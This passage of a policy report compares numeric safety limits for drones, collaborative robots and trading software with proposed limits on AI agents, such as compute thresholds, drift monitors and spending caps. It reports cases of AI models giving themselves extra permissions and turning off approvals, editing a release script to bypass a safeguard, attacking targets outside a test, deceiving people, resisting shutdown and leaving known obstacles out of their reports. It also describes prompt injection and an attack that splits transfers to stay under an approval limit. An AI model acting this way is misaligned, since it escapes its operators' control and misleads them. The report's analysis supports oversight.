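Standards for small drones therefore also measure how many near-collisions a system prevents. The 2020 edition of a specification from the standards body ASTM required a risk ratio of 0.30 against crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, according to *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023). This means the drone may fail to prevent 30 of every 100 near-collisions that would have happened without its avoidance system. The same study estimated a better ratio, 0.004 to 0.24, for two crewed aircraft whose pilots look out for each other. It still judged the drone standard at least as safe, because drones are small and fewer of their near-collisions would be actual collisions.

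ASTM (2025), the current edition, still uses safety performance thresholds of this kind. The FAA also asks operators for risk ratios in its questionnaire *Detect and Avoid Equipment and Systems* (2025). As with simulated drivers, the result depends on which encounters engineers simulate. A drone that is good at avoiding airplanes flying straight might be much worse at avoiding a helicopter that keeps turning.

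Operators who want to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight still need an individual waiver or exemption, and must show how the drone will avoid other aircraft, as GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) explains. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, to replace this case-by-case system. The most disputed part is about who must give way. As summarized in FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), drones would have priority over crewed aircraft except in these cases:

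- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position.
- The encounter takes place in the controlled airspace around busier airports.
- The crewed aircraft is taking off or landing.
- The encounter takes place over the most densely populated areas.

Drones would need to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in that controlled airspace and over those populated areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of an old airplane without a transmitter would have to give way to a drone that might be too small to see in time. More than half of about 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way, and many commenters considered the idea impractical. Others wanted all low-flying aircraft to broadcast their position. The FAA reopened comments on the question in January 2026. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule had been under White House review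 since 10 July and that Congress had set a deadline of 7 December.

### Robots that may touch people

Industrial robots used to work behind fences. When manufacturers began to remove the fences, they needed rules for how close a moving robot may come to a person and how hard it may hit one. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published such rules in 2016 as a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated that material. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

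One method keeps the robot away from people while it moves. It must stop before anyone can reach it, so the minimum distance is a sum:

S = 1.6 × (Tr + Ts) + v × Tr + B + C + Z

The standard walking speed is 1.6 m/s. *Tr* is the system's reaction time, *Ts* is the time the robot then takes to stop, *v* is the robot's speed toward the person, and *B* is its stopping distance. *C* allows for an arm or leg that reaches past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it, and *Z* covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

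Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in another 0.3 s.

| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Person walks toward the robot for 0.4 s | 0.64 m |
| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
| Robot brakes | 0.15 m |
| Allowance for reaching | 0.85 m |
| Allowance for measurement errors | 0.10 m |
| **Minimum distance** | **1.84 m** |

This formula has the same structure as the safe distance in responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). However, RSS assumes that other road users behave reasonably, while the robot formula allows for a person walking straight at the machine until it stops. This is practical in a factory because a stopped robot is safe and the only loss is some production. The robot formula still relies on an assumption about how fast people move. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in 0.4 s, nearly twice the distance the formula allows for.

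The other method permits contact but limits its force and pressure. These are some of the 2016 limits for contact that traps a body part:

| Body region | Maximum force | Maximum pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 120 N/cm² at the breastbone |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 160 N/cm² at the shoulder joint |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 250 N/cm² at the thigh muscle |

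The limits are twice as high for a brief bump from which the person can recoil, except on the head, where the specification allows no increase. Both the force and pressure columns are necessary because a robot pressing a 1 cm² tool tip against someone's breastbone would reach the pressure limit first, at 120 N, while a padded arm would reach the force limit first.

The pressure values come from experiments at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, slowly increasing the pressure until each person felt pain. For each point, the specification sets the limit at the 75th percentile of the results, the pressure by which about three quarters of the volunteers had felt pain. Contact within the limit can therefore hurt, but pain begins well before injury. The force values come from a separate review of earlier research.

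An engineer must also convert a force limit into a speed limit, because a robot's controller can set the speed but not the force of an unexpected collision. The specification treats the body part as a spring. If the energy of the impact all goes into compressing it, then

v = F ÷ √(μk)

where *F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the body part and *μ* (mu) combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part. For a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg, the limit works out at about 0.54 m/s near a person's chest and 1.35 m/s near a free hand, which is light and gets pushed aside. If the hand is trapped against a table, the lower force limit applies and the robot has to go more slowly.

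The pain limits come closer to measuring harm directly than any other numbers in these rules. Researchers could obtain them because it is acceptable to cause volunteers mild pain, but nobody can run the same experiment with cars. The results describe healthy adults, so a robot that meets the limits in a factory might still hurt a child or a frail person in a care home.

### Limits on what trading software can do

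Bad trades don't physically injure anyone, and no sensor can identify them when a program places an order. A purchase that looks foolish may be one half of a sensible hedge. US and European regulators therefore require brokers to limit the size, price and number of orders, and the total amount at risk, but don't ask them to judge whether each order is wise.

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually called the market access rule. The SEC adopted it in 2010 for brokers that connect to an exchange or give their customers such a connection. The broker's systems must reject an order before it reaches the market if

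- it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit,
- its price or size is outside preset bounds, or
- it appears to duplicate another order.

The rule leaves each broker to choose the numbers for these limits, and the broker must be able to defend them as reasonable, much as a carmaker does in a safety case. With limited exceptions, the broker must also keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer with a fast trading program can't switch them off. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

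The European Union's rules under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, are more detailed. Since 2018, firms that trade by algorithm have had to set price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and a limit on the number of messages they send to a trading venue. After a strategy has traded a set number of times, a throttle must disable it until a person switches it back on. Each firm also needs a *kill function*, which can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. This is one of the few numbers the EU sets itself, and it limits the response time of the people and systems overseeing the algorithm rather than the algorithm's behavior.

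Since 2013, US exchanges have also set *price bands* around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5 percent in each direction during most of the day, so a share with an average price of $50 can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the market stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The exchange can apply this rule without knowing who is at fault or whether news justifies the new price, and the pause gives people time to find out.

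### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest brokers in US shares. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, its staff began installing new code in late July 2012 on the eight servers that sent orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

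Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones and was supposed to stop once the full order was filled. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. Power Peg would now keep sending orders indefinitely on the eighth server.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. The company hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The market opened at 9:30, and in about 45 minutes the server made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares, while processing 212 customer orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

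Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Investors rescued it with $400 million within days, and a competitor took it over the following year.

The market access rule had applied for more than a year by then. The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders that had come in. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight relied on people to watch a screen that displayed the positions but didn't raise automatic alerts. The SEC also found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second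 person to check new code, and no adequate instructions for handling a system failure. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

The failure also shows that a limit on the total matters most. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so an ordinary check on the size of single orders would have let nearly all of them through. Only the total was abnormal, and a limit on it would have stopped the program even if no one had understood Power Peg or foreseen the fault.

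Trading controls are the nearest precedent for AI agents, and spending caps for agents already work the same way. A well-clear limit requires a drone to track another aircraft, and a force limit requires a model of the human body, but a cap on exposure requires only a running total and the ability to refuse the next order. However, a program can stay within its cap and still lose its whole allowance on terrible trades or manipulate a share price with small orders. Regulators handle manipulation with separate conduct rules, which investigators usually apply afterwards. A cap also works only if it covers every order. Ten programs with a limit of $1 million each can lose $10 million together if no one adds up their positions, which is why the SEC requires brokers to apply credit and capital limits in the aggregate.

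## What rules for AI agents measure today

As of December 2026, no law or official standard appears to set a numeric limit on what a general-purpose AI agent may do. Most of the numbers in AI laws measure how much computing went into a model or set deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies' own safety policies also define capability levels that trigger safeguards, and the businesses that run agents limit how much the agents can spend and which systems they can use.

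The European truck rule of 2012 sorts vehicles into weight classes and sets a braking requirement for each. AI law also sorts systems into classes, but so far it sets almost no numeric limits on how the systems in each class behave.

### Computing power as a dividing line

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the main threshold in the EU's AI Act.

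| Operations | Rule | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | European Commission guidelines, 2025 | A model that generates text, images or video normally counts as general-purpose |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The law presumes a systemic risk, and the developer must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| 10²⁶ | US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, revoked in 2025 | The developer had to report its training and safety tests to the government |
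| 10²⁶ | State laws in California and, from January 2027, New York | The developer must disclose safety information and report serious incidents |

These numbers determine when a developer takes on additional duties. None of them limits what a model does, so its behavior may stay the same after the developer crosses one.

Governor Gavin Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill that would have set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. The report defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. It calls thresholds "imperfect proxies" because they depend on what people can measure, and people can't always fully measure the risk itself. Most risks also rise gradually. A model that took 1.01 × 10²⁶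 operations to train is hardly more dangerous than one that took 0.99 × 10²⁶, but only the first brings its developer under the state laws.

Compute became the usual measure for practical reasons. Developers can calculate it with fairly authoritative methods and estimate it before training starts, and data center operators may be able to check it. A duty to handle training data carefully would come too late if it depended on benchmark results, which exist only after training, or on user numbers, which exist only after release.

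But Bommasani and colleagues also list serious weaknesses of compute thresholds. Training methods become more efficient, so the same compute produces a more capable model each year. Models for text, images and other media need very different amounts of compute. Compute is also harder to count because developers increasingly use it when a model answers rather than when it trains, and because they train small models on the output of large ones. Nor does compute measure how many people use a model, or for what. They conclude that a compute threshold works best as an easy first filter to find developers who may deserve a closer look.

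The AI Act partly follows this approach. Its Annex XIII lets the Commission consider other measures, including energy use, test results and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a risky model below the threshold. California's law, passed three months after the report, reserves its heaviest duties for companies whose models exceed 10²⁶ operations and whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The report expressed reservations about both measures, since DeepSeek and other fairly small companies have built influential models. Following the report's advice to keep thresholds adjustable, the law requires a state department to review the definitions every year.

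Compute is also a weak measure for agents because it describes the model, while much of an agent's power to do harm comes from its tools. The same model might summarize news articles for one company and pay invoices for another, and its training compute is identical in both jobs.

### Capability levels

Several leading developers have written safety frameworks whose requirements depend on what a model can do. Each developer lists dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and describes one or more levels of each. It tests new models and must have certain safeguards in place before releasing one that has reached any of these levels.

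Most of these levels are defined in words. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Test scores help the company decide whether a model has reached that level, but people there have to judge what counts as meaningful.

A few levels do contain numbers, mainly for AI that speeds up AI research. One sign of OpenAI's "Critical" level was a model that produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a level at which the best model's effective compute would grow about 1,000-fold in a year, compared with an estimated average of 35-fold. Both figures measure the pace of AI progress, so an agent could delete a customer's database without affecting either. The companies chose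 these numbers themselves and can change them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives such levels some official standing. Developers who sign its safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Developers choose where each tier begins, much as manufacturers choose the values under IEEE's standard for automated vehicles.

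Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds based on test results promising because they measure something closer to the risk that lawmakers care about. It is hard to decide which tests to trust. They suggest that company frameworks could lead to agreement within the industry, ideally with outside auditors to keep the comparison fair. Even a trusted capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries to bring it out. A limit on conduct has to cover what an agent does in ordinary use, just as a speed limit covers how fast a car is driven even if the car can go much faster.

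### What the law requires of an agent's conduct

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. It prohibits some conduct by any AI system, such as manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. For high-risk uses, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy and human oversight, including a way to stop the system. The provider must declare how accurate its system is, but the Act sets no minimum. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give figures for compute but not for actions.

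California's law comes closer to regulating conduct, because it requires developers to report some kinds of model behavior. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The law includes no measure of deception, but it gives the developer 15 days to report the incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU code sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days, depending on the kind of serious incident. These deadlines apply to the people in charge, as does the five-second alert rule for European trading firms.

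US standards agencies have started to address agents directly. In October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The title of NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. The first practice covers technical controls, among them:

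- Give agents access only to the information, systems and tools they need for the task.
- Restrict their network access, where possible to a strict list of approved destinations.
- Limit communication between agents to intended channels.
- Build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly.

None of the technical controls contains a number. The document also defines a *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A *near-miss* stops short of this but presents a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it. Traffic researchers defined their near-misses by time to collision, which can be measured. NIST, NSA and CISA instead ask companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work.

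NIST is also working on the more basic problem of how a computer system can tell which agent it is dealing with and what that agent may do. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is part of a NIST series on agents' identity, authentication and authorization. Any official cap on an agent's total activity would need some such system, because nobody can add up an agent's actions without knowing which ones are its own.

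Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that organizations restrict an agent's tools and autonomy in advance and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Organizations set those limits themselves.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under dates set in December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must each hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the pledges are still voluntary, and the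 auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could check this only after someone had written down which access is expected. The companies may put numbers in their internal standards, but the only numbers in the published commitments are dates.

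Two kinds of law come close to a numeric limit on conduct. One kind, in California and New York, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. During long conversations, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human. In California, this applies to users whom the company knows to be minors, and the chatbot must also suggest a break. The three-hour interval is a behavioral threshold because it triggers an action and is measured in a unit that anyone can check. But these laws cover conversation, so they don't apply to an agent that books flights or edits code.

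The other kind of rule regulates an activity, whoever or whatever performs it. An EU rule lets payment companies skip the usual identity check for remote payments of up to €30, as long as payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. An AI agent that makes purchases with its owner's account faces the same limits as its owner. Similarly, an agent that trades shares has to keep its orders within a broker's credit limits.

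### A ceiling on agency

Some researchers want to regulate agents by measuring how independently they behave. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, treat agency as a property separate from intelligence and divide it into three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences from task to task.
- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds without asking for guidance.
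- **Goal persistence** is how doggedly it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

They propose to measure these dimensions inside the model. As a language model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer. A *probe* is a simple formula, trained on examples, that estimates a property from those numbers. Engineers would use multi-step tasks to train one probe for each dimension, and each would have a target between −1 and +1.

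A second set of probes would change the behavior. For each dimension, the system would add a correction at selected layers:

new state = old state + α × v

Here *v* is the direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to, for example, more persistence, and *α* (alpha) is how far to shift those numbers in that direction. A controller would adjust *α* until the measuring probe reached its target. An *α* of 1 is the shift that changes the probe's raw score by one standard deviation on a fixed set of calibration tasks. The unit therefore depends on the tasks chosen, and the same internal change would have a smaller *α* on a set with a wider spread of scores.

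With such a scale, regulators could require tests before release, set different ceilings for different industries, and prohibit any agent above an absolute maximum. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, for reliability. They don't propose values for the ceilings.

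Nobody has tested the idea on agents, and the paper says it needs empirical validation. It builds on a 2024 experiment in which Chen and colleagues used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social status. The experiment makes it plausible that engineers could find similar directions for persistence or independence, but it doesn't show that a score of 0.5 would mean the same thing in two different models, which any legal ceiling would require.

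### Limits on drift and on sequences of actions

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose monitoring an agent's actions while it works. They reason that an agent can have permission for every action it takes and still become unsafe as its behavior changes. Their software, RiskGate, would allow an action only if the evidence that the agent is behaving normally exceeds an estimate of hidden risk by a set margin.

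Part of that risk is *drift*, the difference between the agent's recent behavior and its usual behavior. RiskGate would examine the outcomes of the last 300 transactions and the last 200 tool calls, and measure drift in bits with a standard formula from information theory:

drift = Σ p × log₂(p ÷ q)

For each kind of action, *p* is its share of recent actions and *q* is its usual share. In one of the paper's examples, about 69 percent of an agent's tool calls are balance checks, 20 percent are transfers and 11 percent are account management. The limit is 0.085 bits. The following figures are this report's own calculation from that example, with account management at 10 percent and balance checks making up the rest.

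| Transfers as a share of recent tool calls | Drift | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00 bits | No |
| 30% | 0.04 bits | No |
| 40% | 0.15 bits | Yes |
| 5% | 0.15 bits | Yes |

An agent that almost stops making transfers drifts as far as one that doubles them, so the unit measures change, not danger. The limits aren't based on danger either. The software simulates 5,000 windows of normal behavior and sets each limit so that only 0.5 percent of them would exceed it. With two limits, at most about 1 percent of normal checks would cause a false alarm. The operator decides how many false alarms to accept, and nobody has to estimate how much harm a given number of bits represents.

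Drift can't reveal every problem. In the paper's main example, an attacker gets an agent to attempt five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. Only transfers of $5,000 or more need a second person's approval, so none of these do. After four transfers, the drift is only 0.002 bits. A separate rule, applied to the whole sequence, is meant to catch three or more transfers to one destination that are each below the approval limit but exceed it in total. It blocks the fifth transfer, after the agent has already sent $19,200, although the rule's conditions as written are met at the third.

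RiskGate would also check for unequal treatment. It would raise an alert if the rate at which it blocks one group's requests differs from everyone else's by more than 25 percentage points and the difference is statistically significant. It then combines drift, unequal treatment and the stability of its own settings into an index from −1 to +1. Because the index is a weighted average, it can stay high while one limit is broken. In a second example, involving a credit agent, 38 percent of a minority group's applications are blocked, compared with 12 percent of others. The 26-point gap exceeds the limit, yet the index is still +0.63. The software therefore classifies the agent by its worst result. It can tighten its limits automatically, but only a person can loosen them.

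Both examples are calculations on paper, and Marín and Chaudhary leave measurements with real agents to later work. They also compare RiskGate with eleven failures that other researchers documented during a two-week trial of live agents, including a nine-day loop and the disclosure of 124 email records. By their own assessment, RiskGate would cover two of the failures well, eight partly and one poorly.

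*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), by a research group at the bank Santander, proposes numeric limits for an earlier decision, whether to give a job to AI at all. Its protocol allows full automation of a role only if the net benefit is at least 15 percent, each of four risk scores is below 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weighted average of those scores is below 0.60. The four risks include loss of expertise and damage to trust. The group tried the protocol on simplified profiles of bank roles. A branch adviser scored 0.90 for damage to trust, so under the protocol AI could assist but a person should decide. The group set the weights by its own judgment, and the protocol isn't the bank's official policy.

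### Red lines

Other proposals are prohibitions. In a statement from Beijing in March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western AI scientists said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025, a wider group of scientists and public figures called on governments to agree on such *red lines* by the end of 2026. No such agreement appears to be in force.

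A red line has no unit, since an agent either crosses it or doesn't. Evaluators can look for violations in experiments, and Boddy and Joseph cite several in which models deceived people or resisted being shut down. These experiments don't show how a legal prohibition would work in practice. The US braking standard also allows no failures, but it specifies the test conditions, so a carmaker knows what its cars must pass. For a rule against an agent copying itself without approval, someone would still have to specify the test situations and decide whether, for example, an agent that starts a second instance of itself to share a task has crossed the line.

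### Limits that operators already set

Companies that run agents don't wait for any of this. They already use a few simple controls, most of which are older than AI agents:

| Control | Unit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Dollars per task, day or month | The system refuses the next paid action |
| Rate limit | Requests or tokens per minute | Further requests fail or wait |
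| Run limit | Steps or minutes per task | The task ends |
| Permission scope | A list of tools, files and accounts | The system refuses anything not on the list |
| Approval rule | The type or value of an action | The action waits for a person |

To be reliable, these controls must sit outside the model. When the agent requests an action, such as a payment, separate software checks the agent's identity, its permissions and the amount it has already spent before allowing the action. The check works the same way whatever reasoning led to the request, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model interpreting the limit correctly or complying with it.

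Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, checks permissions this way with written policies. Marín and Chaudhary describe its guarantees for individual requests as strong, but point out that it evaluates each action without taking earlier ones into account. An agent could therefore stay under a limit by dividing a large action into smaller ones. If a person must approve purchases above $50 and the agent has no other limit, it could make a thousand purchases of $49 in a day without asking anyone. A daily cap of $1,000 would stop it after 20.

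Rate limits restrict how fast an agent can do damage and give people time to notice. At 60 requests a minute, an agent can make 86,400 requests in a day, so a rate limit also needs a cap on total requests. A run-time limit of a few hours would have ended the nine-day loop in the live trial on its first day.

The most serious actions often have no natural number to limit. Deleting a backup or emailing a customer list spends almost no money and takes a single request. Operators therefore name such actions and require approval for them, whatever the amount. Coding agents commonly ask before deleting files or running an unfamiliar command. Many also let the user turn this off, leaving only the permissions and caps around the agent as limits.

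## Testing the transfer: what carries over and where numbers fail

A spending cap on an AI agent works much like a credit limit on trading software. How well other numeric limits carry over depends on what the agent does. A small company might use an agent to pay suppliers, answer email and maintain the code of its online shop. Numeric limits would suit the payments well, only some parts of the code work, and the email badly.

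### What made vehicle thresholds workable

Motorway driving has six features that let regulators write numeric rules for it. The agent's jobs share some of them.

| Condition | Motorway driving | Payments | Email | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared units | Meters and seconds | Dollars | None for what a message reveals | None for how serious a flaw is |
| Short, known path from measure to harm | Yes | Usually | No, it runs through the reader | For deleted data, but not for hidden flaws |
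| Bounded domain | Roads without pedestrians | A list of approved payees | Anyone can write to the agent | A test copy of the shop |
| Human comparator | A careful driver | A careful bookkeeper | Careful people disagree | Careful people disagree |
| Observable state | Positions and speeds | Balances and past payments | Senders' intentions stay hidden | The code is visible, its effects only partly |
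| Repeatable tests | Track tests | Tests with dummy accounts | Results vary with wording | Results vary with wording |

Two engineers who measure the same gap between two cars get nearly the same number of meters. An agent's actions are all requests to software tools, but they have no common scale. For example, deleting a scratch file and deleting the customer database each count as one command.

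Measurements on the road are also closely tied to harm. Engineers can use the speed of a collision to estimate how badly it will injure people. Likewise, the loss from a wrong payment is usually its amount minus whatever the bank recovers. But an email does harm through what its readers do next, and nobody can calculate that from the email.

UN Regulation No. 157 allowed automated driving only on certain roads. An operator can restrict an agent in a similar way, but a coding agent can sometimes change its own restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two examples from simulated tasks. In one, a user asked for a helper that would run every hour to find and fix failing code checks. The model gave the helper every available permission in the chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. In the other, a safeguard allowed releases only from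 the main version of the code, and the model edited the release script to add an exception.

Careful driving is a familiar standard because most adults drive. OpenAI applies a similar idea to coding agents, grading their misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at that level or above in 54,218 simulated tasks, about one in 1,600. To judge whether that rate is good, someone would have to count how often human engineers do the same. The result would also depend on whether mistakes are counted per task or per day. An agent that makes half as many mistakes per task as a person, but does 100 times as many tasks a day, makes 50 times as many mistakes a day.

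Careful people disagree about how to answer an angry customer, so a single correct answer would be a poor standard. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark built from published experiments on human thinking, found that AI models' judgments were overconfident and varied less than people's. Two models it tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended to fail on the same experiments. If a company uses one model to check another, both may therefore miss the same mistake.

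A radar can measure the gap to the next car, and an agent can read its account balance just as easily, but the agent can't see why someone sent an email. The email may contain hidden instructions, an attack called *prompt injection*. Marín and Chaudhary cite researchers who found this problem in over 73 percent of the deployed systems they evaluated.

Tests of agents are also hard to repeat, because small changes in wording can change the results. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet use, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent).

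Test length also matters. Marín and Chaudhary cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which agents' task success fell by 42 percent. The decline typically began after about 73 interactions, so a test of 50 interactions would usually have missed it.

### From stopping distance to dollars at risk

For payments, enough of the six conditions hold to make a calculation possible. A car needs some distance to stop, and an agent that starts to make bad payments will spend some money before anyone stops it. The following formula is an original translation of that idea and comes from no existing rule:

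loss before a halt = action rate × value per action × (detection time + stopping time)

Suppose the agent can make 30 payments a minute of up to $200 each, and its operator needs four minutes to notice a fault and one to stop the agent. The exposure is

30 × $200 × 5 = $30,000.

This is a worst case, in which every payment is wrong, each is as large as the limit allows, and the bank recovers nothing. If the company could tolerate a loss of only $5,000, it could change any one of the three terms:

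| Term | Present value | Value needed for $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments per minute | 30 | 5 |
| Maximum payment | $200 | $33 |
| Time to halt | 5 minutes | 50 seconds |

A regulator could set the permitted loss and let each operator choose how to stay within it. An operator that takes longer to notice faults would then have to run its agent more slowly, as a car with weak brakes must leave a longer gap.

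Detection time is the least certain term. If the agent works overnight and nobody checks on it for eight hours, the exposure rises to almost $2.9 million. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. At that rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. Slow losses can be harder to detect than fast ones. A false weekly invoice for $49, for example, may go unnoticed for years.

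An alert based on the running total catches slow losses because it goes off at the same amount however long the agent takes to reach it. The exposure is then the alert level plus whatever the agent spends before people stop it. If the alert is set at $2,000 and people take one minute to stop an agent that spends $6,000 a minute, the exposure is $8,000. A hard cap works without waiting for people to respond. If software outside the agent refuses any payment that would take the total above $5,000, the agent can make at most 25 payments of $200.

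The cap also blocks legitimate payments on a day when the company owes its suppliers $6,000. An operator has to weigh this error, which is like a vehicle braking needlessly for a parked car, against the losses the cap prevents.

Even for payments, the formula leaves out some harm. It covers a single agent, but a limit must apply to everything one company runs, as with trading programs. A spending limit also can't prevent the damage an agent does by not paying. If it misses a $150 insurance premium, the company could be uninsured when its warehouse burns down.

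### One leaked document, one misleading sentence

Now suppose the agent attaches the wrong document to an email, or tells a customer something misleading. The same terms give these results:

| Term | Payments | Leaked document | Misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 30 per minute | One is enough | One is enough |
| Value per action | Up to $200 | No agreed value | No agreed value |
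| Detection time | 4 minutes | May never end | May never end |
| Stopping time | 1 minute | Too late after the first email | Too late once the customer has read it |
| Exposure | $30,000 | Undefined | Undefined |

Nobody can assign a number to the value of each action. A document might be a lunch menu or a plan to buy a competitor, and the plan may be worthless the day after the company announces it. In the two-week trial of live agents that Marín and Chaudhary discuss, one failure disclosed 124 email records. That count is exact, but it doesn't measure the harm, which would be much greater if the records were medical letters than if they were newsletters.

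A company could assign a price of, say, $50 per record and arrive at $6,200. That total would look as precise as the figure for payments, but the price per record would be a guess. Stopping the agent wouldn't stop the harm, because recipients can keep forwarding the document.

People may not even agree on whether a sentence is misleading. Suppose the agent tells a customer that a jacket is "waterproof" when it only resists light rain. Someone who wears it to the bus stop gets a wet shirt, while a mountaineer could die of cold. A reply can also mislead without saying anything false, if it leaves out something the reader needed to know. OpenAI tests its models for this kind of failure. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for OpenAI's newest models, says they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work.

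Numbers can still help with email if they limit how quickly an action becomes final, since this doesn't require a value for the harm. If the mail system holds every outgoing message for ten minutes, and the operator can detect a mistake and stop the message within five, the document never leaves the company. The rule would be:

holding time > detection time + stopping time

This works well for a wrong attachment, which software can often detect from a label or a list of recipients, but badly for the sentence about the jacket, because nothing about that email looks unusual.

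Companies can set similar limits on agents that work on code. If a company backs up its database every hour, an agent that deletes the database destroys at most an hour of new data, provided it can't delete the backups too. If the company first releases each change to 1 percent of its 100,000 customers, a faulty change reaches at most 1,000 people before the company decides whether to continue. These limits reduce the number of people affected and the amount of work lost, but they don't measure how much a security flaw would harm each person.

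### The case for borrowing from vehicles

Limits on exposure, speed and irreversible actions carry over to AI agents because, like brokers' limits, they don't require anyone to judge whether an action was wise. Operators can test a payment cap in an afternoon by asking the agent to exceed it.

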